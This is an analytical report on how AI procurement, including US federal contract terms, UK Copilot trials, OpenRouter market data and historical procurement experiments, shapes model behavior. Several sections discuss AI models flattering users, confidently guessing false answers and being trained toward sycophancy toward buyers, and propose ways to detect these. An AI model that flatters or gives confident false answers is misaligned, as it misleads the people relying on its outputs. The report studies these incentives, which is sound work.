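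Officials might privately dislike a well-supported finding about climate or vaccines and treat it as ideological. A vendor that knows the government can suspend its model at any time, after tests the vendor can't see, may train the model to avoid the subject or soften the answer. Terms meant to promote truth would then encourage sycophancy toward the buyer. These accounts contain no evidence that this has happened, but the risk would be smaller if the government published examples of what it considers unacceptable.

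The accuracy requirement could also protect vendors. A vendor accused of bias could defend an answer by showing that it was accurate and supported by evidence, and the final text names scientific inquiry and objectivity. How much this helps depends on whether agencies give reasons when they stop using a model.

### Political-bias tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies published tests of political bias within four months of the July 2025 order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It measured behavior such as stating political opinions as the model's own, presenting only one side and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones.

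Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* followed in November. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political viewpoints and had a model grade whether both prompts in a pair received equally good answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, ahead of GPT-5 at 89% but behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%. Anthropic released the test so that others could repeat it, which partly answers the objection that the company was judging its own product.

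The timing suggests that the order may have encouraged the companies to publish, since vendors could expect federal buyers to ask for evidence of neutrality. The timing is much weaker evidence that the order changed how the companies trained their models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks after the order, too soon for the order to have much influence on its training. Anthropic says some of its training for even-handedness dates to early 2024. Both companies also had other reasons to care about political bias, because their customers include people of all political views.

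Developers may also have influenced buyers. In a clause dated April 2026, the Energy Department asks contractors for prompt-pair tests where feasible, and Anthropic had published a large test of this kind five months earlier. Researchers used paired prompts long before either document, so the department may have taken the idea from elsewhere. But a buyer that doesn't know how to measure a quality will naturally look at what sellers already measure, and may then reward them for work they have already done.

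### Models built for government

Products designed for agencies show more clearly that developers respond to government buyers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. Anthropic said it used direct feedback from those customers to build the models, and that they refused less often when working with classified information. It also said they better understood intelligence and defense documents and languages important to national security.

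Ordinary models may refuse a request about a document marked secret because such documents usually shouldn't be in a chat. Intelligence analysts handle them every day, so this refusal is useless to them. Refusing fewer of these requests doesn't necessarily mean a model will help someone build a weapon. Anthropic said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, although outsiders can't easily check a product used on classified networks.

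Claude Gov came before the July 2025 order and the later clauses, so they can't explain it. Anthropic probably made it to meet the buyers' needs, which it gave as the reason for the product. Claude Gov is good evidence that a valuable group of customers can obtain different model behavior, most likely through some additional training, although the announcement didn't describe the method. Because Anthropic sold it separately, it is poor evidence that government buyers change the models everyone else uses.

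In 2024 Anthropic introduced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. Such an exception changes which uses are permitted and may require no change to the model. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI announced in January 2025, let agencies run OpenAI's models in their own Microsoft cloud environment. This hosting arrangement met the agencies' security requirements without new training.

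### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest conflict between a buyer's terms and a developer's safety policy came in early 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces it to the Department of Defense's ultimatum that Anthropic let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit the model's use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

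One of Anthropic's reasons, given by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon held that the law and its own rules, not a supplier's policy, should determine what the military does. Both arguments concern who may decide how a model is used, and neither side was asking for a model that was more or less honest.

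The dispute also shows that a large buyer can't always get what it wants by threatening to leave. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. That is $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in February 2026. Anthropic could lose more under the order to all agencies and the Pentagon's move to label it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defense contractors. It kept its two restrictions anyway and went to court.

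OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the order. The company said the contract permitted all lawful purposes but included protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it would keep control of its safety systems and run the models in the cloud. The agreement changed the contract terms and how OpenAI supplied the product. It was reached within days, so it can't have depended on training a new general model, but it may affect what OpenAI later builds for the military.

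GSA published its first draft about a week after the order, with almost the same phrase about lawful purposes. Burr & Forman present the dispute as background to the draft, and the clause's February date fits that account. But the Pentagon had already told its officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, and that policy may have led to both the dispute and GSA's wording.

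Anthropic lost federal business in the dispute but didn't change its policy on the two uses. The dispute also led to a new contract for OpenAI, with permissions that Anthropic had rejected. If other developers expect the same treatment, they may write looser usage policies before any agency asks, and may train models to refuse fewer military requests. Researchers could look for this by comparing refusal rates in general models released before and after February 2026, but they would have to separate the Pentagon's influence from that of the many commercial customers who also dislike refusals.

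## Surveys, pilots and market data: what organizations say they value and what they pay for

Most companies that buy AI don't publish scoring tables or contracts, so researchers find out what these companies value by asking them, looking at what they measure in trials, or studying what they buy.

### What a survey answer can mean

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on how companies use AI has relied almost entirely on surveys. The surveys it cites on demand for language models come from Kong, a software company, and from two venture capital firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures. Investors benefit when the market looks large and when companies they partly own look like its leaders. Menlo, for example, has invested in Anthropic. Menlo estimated that companies' spending on API access to models grew from $3.5 billion to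 $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. The estimate may be right, but a statistical office or a university would be a better source for a ranking of what buyers care about.

Even a neutral survey can mislead if its terms are ambiguous. A hospital manager who ticks "safety" as a top concern may mean that patient records must not leak, that the tool must not insult anyone, or that it must not invent a drug dose. The first is data security, which a vendor can provide without changing the model. "Reliability" may mean that the service rarely goes down or that its answers are usually right. A survey that combines these meanings can't show whether buyers want honest models.

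Rankings also don't show how much of one quality a buyer would give up for another. It would be more informative to ask buyers to choose between a tool that costs $20 per user and makes six false statements in every 100, and one that costs $30 and makes two. Developers would have a reason to reduce false statements if most buyers chose the second tool. If most chose the first, their ranking of accuracy above price would matter little.

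### Minutes saved in British government trials

A pilot is better evidence of what a buyer values than a survey answer, because the buyer has to decide what to measure. In late 2024 the British government ran several trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Excel and Teams. The largest covered 20,000 civil servants in 13 departments. BABL AI's *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* reports a headline result of 26 minutes saved a day on average, a self-reported figure. It lists the aims as finding out whether such tools could improve efficiency, reduce routine work and increase job satisfaction, none of which requires checking whether Copilot's answers were true.

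The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 3,549 staff in central office roles. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day, using a statistical model that analyzes several related outcomes together. Ninety percent of users said Copilot helped them save time. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported that 73% said the quality of their work had improved. This is the closest the headline results come to measuring accuracy, but users were judging work they had produced with the tool.

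The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licenses from October to December 2024 and evaluated what staff used the tool for, whether it saved them time and whether they were satisfied (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). The main method was a diary study in which staff recorded their tasks, time saved, satisfaction and the accuracy of the output. The department reports that 32% of participants responded. The evaluators also interviewed staff and observed them doing set exercises (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*).

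The observed exercises showed faults that measuring time alone would have missed. Staff using Copilot made slides over seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Copilot saved the most time on written work, while some other tasks took longer than they would have without it. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the department found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. Yet 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied.

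The trial shows that users can be highly satisfied with a tool even when its benefits are modest or uncertain. A department that renewed on satisfaction alone would have treated the trial as a clear success. The trial was too short and too small to show that Copilot can't improve productivity. It also provided no good estimate of how the same staff would have done without the tool, and about 70% of the licenses went to volunteers, who were probably keener than their colleagues.

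### False and flattering answers in a time-saving study

A pilot that measures minutes saved can favor the less honest of two tools. Suppose each tool drafts a briefing that would take an official an hour to write, and each draft contains two doubtful figures and needs 30 minutes of editing. The first tool marks the figures, and the official spends another 10 minutes checking them. The second presents them with full confidence, and the official sends the briefing without checking them. The pilot records a saving of 20 minutes for the first tool and 30 for the second.

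If a colleague later spends 40 minutes correcting a false figure, the official's own report won't include that time. The Department for Business and Trade set out to study effects on colleagues as well as users, which would help if the errors surfaced within three months. It also asked staff about accuracy in diaries, which would reveal the errors they noticed but not a plausible false statistic that nobody looked up. The poor slides were easier to catch because an observer can see that a slide is badly made without knowing whether its contents are true.

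Flattery would be even harder to detect. An official who asks whether a policy paper is convincing and is told that it is may finish sooner, feel more satisfied and report that the paper is better. All three trials would have recorded these effects as benefits. Experiments can test how much users in general prefer flattering answers, but none of the trials' measures would have counted against a tool that gave them.

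A department could fix much of this cheaply. It could have experts check a random sample of the tool's outputs for false claims. To test for flattery, it could submit the same draft twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's, and see whether the tool's verdict changed. If the department used both results in deciding whether to renew, the vendor would have a reason to care about them.

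### What records of purchases show about price

The best public data on purchases come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. Customers can switch models by editing one line of code, and OpenRouter publishes how many tokens (word fragments) each model reads and writes. Researchers can therefore compare each model's use with its price, speed and test scores.

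Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from open-source models, which many companies host and sell at different prices. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day and found an elasticity of −1.11. A host that cut its price by 10% would therefore sell about 12% more tokens, leaving its revenue almost unchanged. Part of this response comes from OpenRouter's software, which often chooses a host for the customer and favors cheap ones.

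Other studies compare different models, which is closer to a buyer's choice between developers. Lisk's undergraduate thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), grouped 53 models into 20 products by developer and price tier. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used more than two years of weekly data on individual model versions. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues drew a trend line through a chart of cost and use. They work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, which gain from demand for a marketplace with many models.

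| Study | What it compares | Price elasticity | How it accounts for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-source model | −1.11 | The model is the same |
| Lisk | Groups of similar models from one developer | −0.78 | Users' votes between answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Versions of models | About −0.7 | Benchmark scores |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models on one chart | −0.05 to −0.07 | No adjustment |

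The last figure is by far the smallest, probably because better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. The other estimates are more credible but also have weaknesses. Lisk's estimate changes from −0.78 to −1.10 under a different assumption about total market size. Zhang and colleagues couldn't find a reliable source of price changes unrelated to quality, and warn that their estimate may understate how much buyers care about price.

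Together the studies suggest that price matters but doesn't dominate. From May to September 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and $0.23 for open ones. Closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens, although open ones performed roughly 90% as well. These figures come from an earlier study cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Buyers evidently paid for something besides average test scores, which could include honesty, but also security, speed, customer support or a familiar name.

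### How strongly buyers reward capability

Capability has a large effect on sales. Zhang and colleagues combined scores from dozens of benchmarks into one scale and found that, other things equal, a model one standard deviation higher has about 15 times the market share. They estimate that an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation would raise a model's share by almost a third, about as much as cutting its price by a third. If buyers respond twice as strongly to price, as some developers' profit margins suggest, a price cut of about 18% would have the same effect.

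This gives developers a powerful incentive to train for whatever the benchmarks measure. It encourages honesty where a benchmark penalizes false answers, but discourages it where, as Kalai and colleagues showed, the scoring rewards guessing. This can happen even if buyers don't prefer guessing, as long as they prefer models that score well or have the abilities that usually accompany a high score.

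A one-standard-deviation improvement in capability multiplies a model's share by about 20 in programming but by less than 5 in law and health. Zhang and colleagues suggest that capability matters more where a model's failure makes the customer's product fail. Programmers also find out quickly whether code runs. If that explains part of the difference, developers have less incentive to make models accurate on tasks where users have more trouble checking the answers.

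In late 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, users on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.16 per million prompt tokens for legal work and $1.40 for search engine optimization (making web pages rank higher in search results). Much of the legal work may have been simple, such as sorting thousands of documents, and cheap models may have done it accurately, so the price gap doesn't show that buyers value truth in legal work less than their website's ranking. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly software developers, and about half of the traffic is programming. Large firms with negotiated contracts, including most hospitals and law firms, buy elsewhere.

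### Whether buyers leave

A developer can learn from losing customers only if customers leave. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, whose customers probably include more established companies. In any month, more than half of the firms used a single model. The share using several had doubled in two years from about 25%, but for most of those firms, one model still accounted for over 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues reasonably interpret this as experimentation.

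When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while models from OpenAI and Google were hardly affected. Other releases seemed to attract new demand without displacing any model. Fradkin had noticed this difference in an earlier study, *Demand for LLMs* (2025). MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* adds that older models often keep users though switching looks easy, perhaps because testing a replacement is expensive or because customers have built their software around one model. Lisk similarly found that customers who respond to a price change mostly stay within either open or closed models. The response was about 15 times as strong within each group as between them.

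Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rival developers take about four-fifths of what it loses in its first year. This is compatible with the previous finding, despite appearing to contradict it, because the market is growing so quickly. A model can keep most of its existing customers and maintain its sales while its share falls sharply because new business goes to rivals. The case studies of releases also covered only about 20 days on either side of each launch, which is too short for many customers to switch.

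Market share can also shift within a year. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers handled 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, although their total use was still rising. The earlier figure of 80% covered all closed models, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but the drop is too large to be explained by that difference.

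The loss of existing customers matters most for model honesty, but it happens slowly. If a law firm is annoyed that its model invents precedents but waits for the same developer's next version, the developer doesn't lose a sale and may never learn of the complaint. New customers put more pressure on developers, but they have had the least time to discover how often a model is wrong.

### The missing test of demand for honesty

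None of the three main statistical studies of OpenRouter measures honesty separately, so none can show whether honest models sell better. Demirer and colleagues' preferred method couldn't have detected such an effect even with that measure, because it compares companies that host the same model, and a model that invents citations does so whichever company runs it. Their equation includes speed, delay and the length of text a model can handle, all of which can vary between hosts.

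Lisk measures quality by people's votes between pairs of answers. If voters like flattery, a flattering model counts as a better one, and the study can't separate flattery from quality. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the reward for capability may include the effect of qualities they didn't measure, such as reliability.

Researchers could add the missing measure. In a simplified version of Zhang and colleagues' equation, with a term for guessing, the sales of model i would follow

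ln(sᵢ/s₀) = θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢ − ηhᵢ + other factors

Here sᵢ is the model's market share, s₀ is the share of models outside the comparison, kᵢ is capability, pᵢ is price and hᵢ is the rate at which the model guesses when it lacks the answer. An η clearly above zero would mean that buyers avoid models that guess. An η near zero would mean that buyers don't care or can't tell which models guess. Estimating η would require many models whose guessing rates differ for reasons unrelated to their other strengths, but a new release usually changes capability, price and guessing rate together.

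*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analyzes votes on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors generally preferred models with high benchmark scores, which suggests that they recognize quality to some extent, but they strongly disliked tentative answers. A tentative answer isn't necessarily an honest one, since a model may hedge on questions it can answer reliably. Still, a developer that trained on such votes would have a reason to make its model sound more certain. Caoui finds that OpenAI's and Google's models did become more assertive over time, while Anthropic's stayed about the same. These voters weren't buying for an organization, and they faced no consequences if a confident answer was wrong.

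### How often leading models guess

A direct measure of guessing does exist. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, sorts the responses into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. It then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

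hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of these that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part. If a model misses 40 of 100 questions, answering 10 wrongly and declining 30, its rate is 25%. This is different from the share of all its answers that are false.

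Competing models differ greatly in how often they give a false answer to a question they can't answer correctly. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its high effort setting and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59%, also at maximum effort.

A high rate doesn't necessarily make a model a bad purchase. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the same test, 67, because it answers 79% of the questions correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it must answer about 12% of the questions wrong. That is about 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, close to the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

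By comparison, an imaginary model that answers 50% correctly and has a rate of 4% would give only 2 wrong answers in 100 but leave 48 questions unanswered or partly answered, for a net score of 48. A buyer for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good would be better off with Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 79 − 12 = 67. For a law firm that loses nine times as much from a wrong answer as it gains from a right one, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 and the imaginary model scores 50 − 9 × 2 = 32, so the more cautious model is the better choice.

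Developers can also change this behavior quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% isn't comparable with November's 59%. On a different test of obscure facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models answered wrongly instead of refusing 98–99% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models. Developers evidently know how to reduce guessing, and some have done far more of it than others.

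### What so wide a spread says about market pressure

Leading developers sell models whose guessing rates differ by a factor of about 15, in a market where a small gain in capability is worth a great deal. This would be expected if few buyers measured guessing or cared much about it. If most buyers checked for guessing and refused to tolerate it, developers with high rates would lose sales until they reduced them, and rates would converge on a low level.

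But buyers may want different things. A company that uses a model to suggest product names loses little from a bad guess, while one that uses a model to draft contracts may lose a lot. Strong competition could then produce models that guess at different rates to suit different customers. Demirer and colleagues' finding that no model leads in every kind of task makes this plausible. Ruling it out would require showing that law firms and hospitals buy models with high guessing rates about as often as marketing agencies do.

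Many organizations also don't use models the way AA-Omniscience tests them, which is without letting them look anything up. A business that connects its model to a search engine or its own documents could care a great deal about false answers and still ignore this rate. Buyers can also change the rate through settings and instructions. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 4% of the relevant questions at medium effort but 11% at high effort, so some of the spread reflects how the firm ran the models.

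The rate can also make an accurate model seem prone to guessing. A model that misses only 20 questions in 100 misses mostly hard ones, perhaps including many where a common misconception makes the wrong answer look certain. A weaker model also misses easier questions, and may more readily identify those as ones it can't answer. Two developers under equal pressure to avoid guessing could therefore end up with different rates.

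Leading models also stay on top for only a few months, and buyers may need longer than that to discover how often a new one guesses. Scores have improved even so. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test first appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 13. A year later the best score was 67, on a harder set of questions. Much of this improvement came from greater knowledge, which developers had reason to pursue whether or not anyone was paying for honesty.

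Errors that buyers notice seem to vary less between models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models from four developers and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned didn't exist, depending on the model. Programmers usually discover an invented package when they try to install it, unless an attacker has published malicious code under that name, so customers can complain within minutes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests count different things and the five models are older than the ones with guessing rates of 4% and 59%. Developers also compete hardest on programming, and they may have reduced these errors simply by making their models better at code.

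## Natural experiments: when large buyers changed what an industry made

Market data show what buyers choose, but rarely whether their choices changed what sellers made. A natural experiment can help. It occurs when an event changes conditions for some firms and leaves similar firms alone. Researchers usually then calculate

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the unaffected group)

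This comparison removes any trend the groups share, such as falling computing costs, but it misleads if the affected group would have changed faster anyway. The studies below cover AI firms in China and several older industries.

### Police contracts and facial-recognition software in China

Chinese police forces buy facial-recognition software from private firms, which gain access to surveillance video they can train on. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether this access changed what the firms made for other customers, such as software that recognizes shoppers. They compared two groups of firms that had all won contracts, because agencies probably choose stronger firms and a comparison with firms that had no contracts would mislead. In the first group, 387 firms won their first contract from a public security agency in a prefecture with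 an above-average density of new high-resolution cameras. The other 532 won theirs where cameras were scarcer and the agency had less video to share.

Three years after the first contract, firms with little video had released about 5.8 more commercial software products than expected from trends common to all the firms, and firms with plenty of video had released about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products, or 20% of the earlier level, is the estimated effect of the richer data. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 52%.

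Firms that were about to grow may have been better at winning the data-rich contracts. The winners of those contracts were older, had more capital and had already released more software. But the two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, and the estimate hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for these differences. A program sorted the products by intended customer with a median accuracy of only 72%, so it may have counted some government software as commercial. The result held when the researchers kept only the highest-confidence classifications. Still, a count of releases doesn't show whether any of the software was accurate.

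The study is good evidence that a government contract can change products for everyone else, but the data that came with the contract caused the change, rather than the police's selection criteria. The study is therefore most relevant to AI customers who let developers train on their data, a practice that standard business and federal terms largely rule out.

A later study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), looked at contracts that police agencies signed after local unrest. Within two years of their first such contract, firms had released about 10 more software products, a 49% increase that included commercial products. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. The comparison group was firms that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places. The researchers also predicted unrest from the weather, which no firm can influence, and got similar results.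 Police in a tense city may still choose suppliers more carefully than other agencies do.

Police contracts signed after unrest did not hold back commercial software compared with other police contracts. In multitask theory terms, work for the police and for shops seem to have supported each other, probably because both used the same data and algorithms.

### Green-building rules in California

A buyer can also change an industry without supplying any data. In the 2000s, some California cities began requiring new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which a nonprofit council had launched in 1998. A building earns LEED points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up a polluted site. The rules didn't apply to private builders, but Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined whether those in the same cities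 adopted the standard anyway.

Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 cities that had adopted a rule with 180 that hadn't. They matched on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how green the residents were. After matching, the groups no longer differed significantly in income, education or solar installations. Private developers in the cities with a rule registered 2.1 more LEED projects for each year since its adoption. (Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30% increase, but they divide a yearly figure by an average total for eight years.) The number of architects, contractors and other professionals who had passed the LEED exam also rose by about 9 a year more than in the matched cities, although this estimate is less certain.

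Cities that adopt such rules may have had a growing interest in green building that Prius ownership doesn't capture. Simcoe and Toffel tested whether registrations sped up within each city after it adopted a rule, and the estimate was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neighboring cities without a rule provide better evidence, since they hadn't chosen the policy. Private registrations there sped up slightly, but professionals in those cities had begun passing the exam at a faster rate before the rule next door took effect.

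Simcoe and Toffel argue that builders were waiting for trained architects while architects were waiting for clients, and that the cities' guaranteed demand ended the wait. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the rules merely made people aware of LEED. Simcoe and Toffel also estimate that each private registration led about three more professionals in the same city to qualify.

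The study measured LEED certificates, not energy use. Engineering studies link LEED to lower energy use, but a builder can earn points from design features that save no energy. Simcoe and Toffel also warn that a sharp cutoff can lead suppliers, including some who would otherwise have done better, to aim just above it. A minimum accuracy score in an AI tender could have the same drawback.

### Medicare's price cuts for home medical equipment

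Medicare, the US insurance program for people aged 65 and over, pays suppliers rather than manufacturers for wheelchairs and oxygen machines, and the suppliers choose which brands to stock. It can therefore influence manufacturers only through a middleman, as a hospital that buys a tool from an application vendor can influence the AI developer only through the vendor. From 2009, Medicare cut what it paid for some types of equipment, partly through auctions among suppliers. *The Long-Run Impacts of Regulated Price Cuts* (Ji and Rogers, 2024) compares 13 categories of equipment that had cuts with 38 that had none.

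Seven to ten years later, prices in the affected categories had fallen by 61% relative to the others. The pressure reached manufacturers, since those more exposed to the cuts lost 44% of their revenue relative to those less exposed. Applications to sell new devices fell by 25%. Patents fell by 75%, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The share of Medicare claims for repairs or replacements rose by 0.8 percentage points, to about three times its earlier level.

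Medicare's billing codes specified features such as size and material but left out brand and most other signs of quality. Suppliers could therefore switch to cheaper equipment without breaking any rule, much as Hart and colleagues' theory of contracting predicts.

Medicare chose the categories on which it spent the most, so they already differed from the others before the cuts. But the two groups had followed similar trends, and the later declines were larger where Medicare made up more of the market, which would be hard to explain by another cause. The repair figures are more doubtful, because suppliers may have promoted repairs when they earned less from each sale. Hospitals, which generally buy directly from manufacturers, also became more likely to report problems with the affected equipment, but that result is only marginally significant.

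### Artificial limbs in two wars

Medicare's cuts reduced the amount of innovation without turning it toward cheaper production. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, found that the Union government did change the direction of innovation when it bought artificial limbs during the American Civil War. It paid a fixed $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm. One leading manufacturer told the government that a leg cost him $150 to make. A board of physicians approved the models, and each veteran then chose his own.

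Clemens and Rogers read about 1,200 patents and trained a program to classify about 750,000 more by the qualities they emphasized. The average share of limb patents that emphasized low cost, simplicity or adjustability more than doubled from 16%, while it hardly changed for other medical and mechanical inventions. Patents for arms, on which the government's price left less room for profit, shifted toward cost more than patents for legs. The government was also a dominant customer. It bought about $91,000 worth of limbs a year, while the whole industry had produced $53,000 worth in 1859. If sales to other buyers stayed at the 1859 level, the government made up about 63% of demand.

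The patents also put more emphasis on comfort. That emphasis fell in the First World War, when military doctors had more say in which limbs veterans wore. The doctors wanted veterans back at work, and inventors wrote more about attachments for jobs such as welding and woodwork. British patents changed in the same way. Clemens and Rogers acknowledge that much else differed between two wars half a century apart. Patents also record what inventors chose to stress, not how well the limbs worked.

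Even so, the comparison suggests that it matters who in an organization chooses the product. Civil War veterans could feel whether an artificial leg hurt, so their choices rewarded comfort. An office worker choosing an AI tool can similarly reward speed, but usually can't tell which of two confidently worded answers is false.

### Patient satisfaction and hospital pay

The closest parallel to buying AI based on user approval is a Medicare program that pays hospitals partly according to how patients rate their stay. *Measuring Patient Experience and Patient Satisfaction* reports that HCAHPS, the standard patient survey, has been used nationally since 2006 and has counted toward payment under this program since 2012. Patients often can't judge whether their treatment was right, though they know whether they felt better.

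The dispute centered on the survey's pain questions, which asked how often a patient's pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help. Critics argued that doctors could raise the scores by prescribing more opioids, which are effective but addictive. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS proposes eliminating pain management from HCAHPS payment score* quotes the US health department as reporting that many clinicians felt pressure to overprescribe. Bateman, in the advocacy outlet Heartland Daily News, describes a study in which most clinicians believed that hospitals had contributed to the opioid epidemic and named Medicare's payment policy as the main driver. Both articles report clinicians' perceptions, which don't establish that prescriptions rose because of the policy.

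ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organization, reports that a Michigan study of claims from more than 31,000 patients at 47 hospitals found no association between a hospital's pain scores and the opioids its patients received after surgery. Pain scores averaged 69.5 in the fifth of the sample with the lowest prescribing and 69.1 in the fifth with the highest, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*.

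The Michigan study compared hospitals by how much they prescribed, not by whether they were paid for satisfaction, so it can't show whether the payments changed prescribing. A doctor who wrongly believed that opioids raised scores might still have prescribed too many. Hospitals whose patients were in more pain may also have prescribed more and scored lower, which would hide any benefit of opioids to the scores, although the study adjusted for the mix of cases and earlier opioid use.

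Hospitals had little money at stake. *Economic analysis of implementing virtual reality therapy for pain among hospitalized patients* calculated that raising both the pain score and the overall rating from the national average to the maximum would have earned a hospital $5.50 more per patient, or $27,500 a year for 5,000 patients. If the policy did change treatment, concern about public rankings or pressure from managers may have mattered more than the payment.

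There is also evidence that satisfied patients get good care. *Data-Driven Identification of Risk Factors of Patient Satisfaction* cites research that links higher satisfaction with fewer readmissions within 30 days and fewer deaths in hospital. Good nursing could easily cause all three, so these correlations don't show that paying for satisfaction improves care. They do suggest that patients' ratings partly reflect quality, and that a hospital can raise them by giving better care.

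Medicare removed the pain questions from its payment formula starting in fiscal year 2018. The agency said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions affected prescribing, but it wanted to remove any financial pressure, according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*. HFMA's *Patient Experience* reports that the scores remained public. But the American Society of Anesthesiologists' concern had been public reporting, according to its *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey* (2016).

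According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, the replacement questions asked how often staff talked with patients about their pain and how to treat it. These questions were better designed because patients can answer them accurately and a prescription alone doesn't earn a good score. A company could likewise ask its staff whether an AI tool had flagged the uncertain parts of its answers, instead of whether they liked the answers.

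### Four conditions for carrying the results over

Whether these results apply to AI models depends on the buyer's share of demand, whether buyers can check quality, whether all customers get the same product, and whether a supplier can make a separate version for one buyer.

| Case | Buyer's share of demand | Can buyers check quality? | Same product for all? | Separate version for one buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
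| Facial recognition in China | Large, but not measured | Studies counted products, not accuracy | No, but shared data and algorithms | Yes |
| Green buildings | About 26% of US repair and maintenance construction, for all levels of government | Certificates yes, energy savings less easily | No, but shared expertise | Yes |
| Home medical equipment | 58% on average in affected categories | Price yes, durability only after use | Largely | Yes, but approval can be costly |
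| Civil War limbs | About 63% | Comfort yes | No, each limb needed fitting | Yes |
| Hospital care | Large, but little of it tied to ratings | Pain relief yes, correct treatment often not | No | Yes, for each patient |
| Language models | Small for almost any single buyer | Price and speed yes, honesty rarely | Largely | Yes, often by changing settings |

The results are hard to apply to a single purchaser of AI, mainly because its market share is much smaller than Medicare's. If the effect of Medicare's price cuts were proportional to its market share, a buyer with 1% of the market would have had about one fifty-eighth of the average effect. But thousands of companies that all choose on price, or on a satisfaction survey, may together have as large a share as Medicare. Criteria that many buyers share should therefore matter more to developers than the weights in any one tender.

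The medical-equipment result applies to AI best where quality is hard to see. AI buyers also press for lower prices through middlemen, and a decline in honesty is even harder for them to notice than a broken wheelchair was for Medicare's patients. But the comparison is limited because falling computing costs let AI developers cut prices without cutting quality, and their revenue has been growing quickly. Ji and Rogers' theory predicts that lower prices needn't reduce innovation if firms can still recover their research costs.

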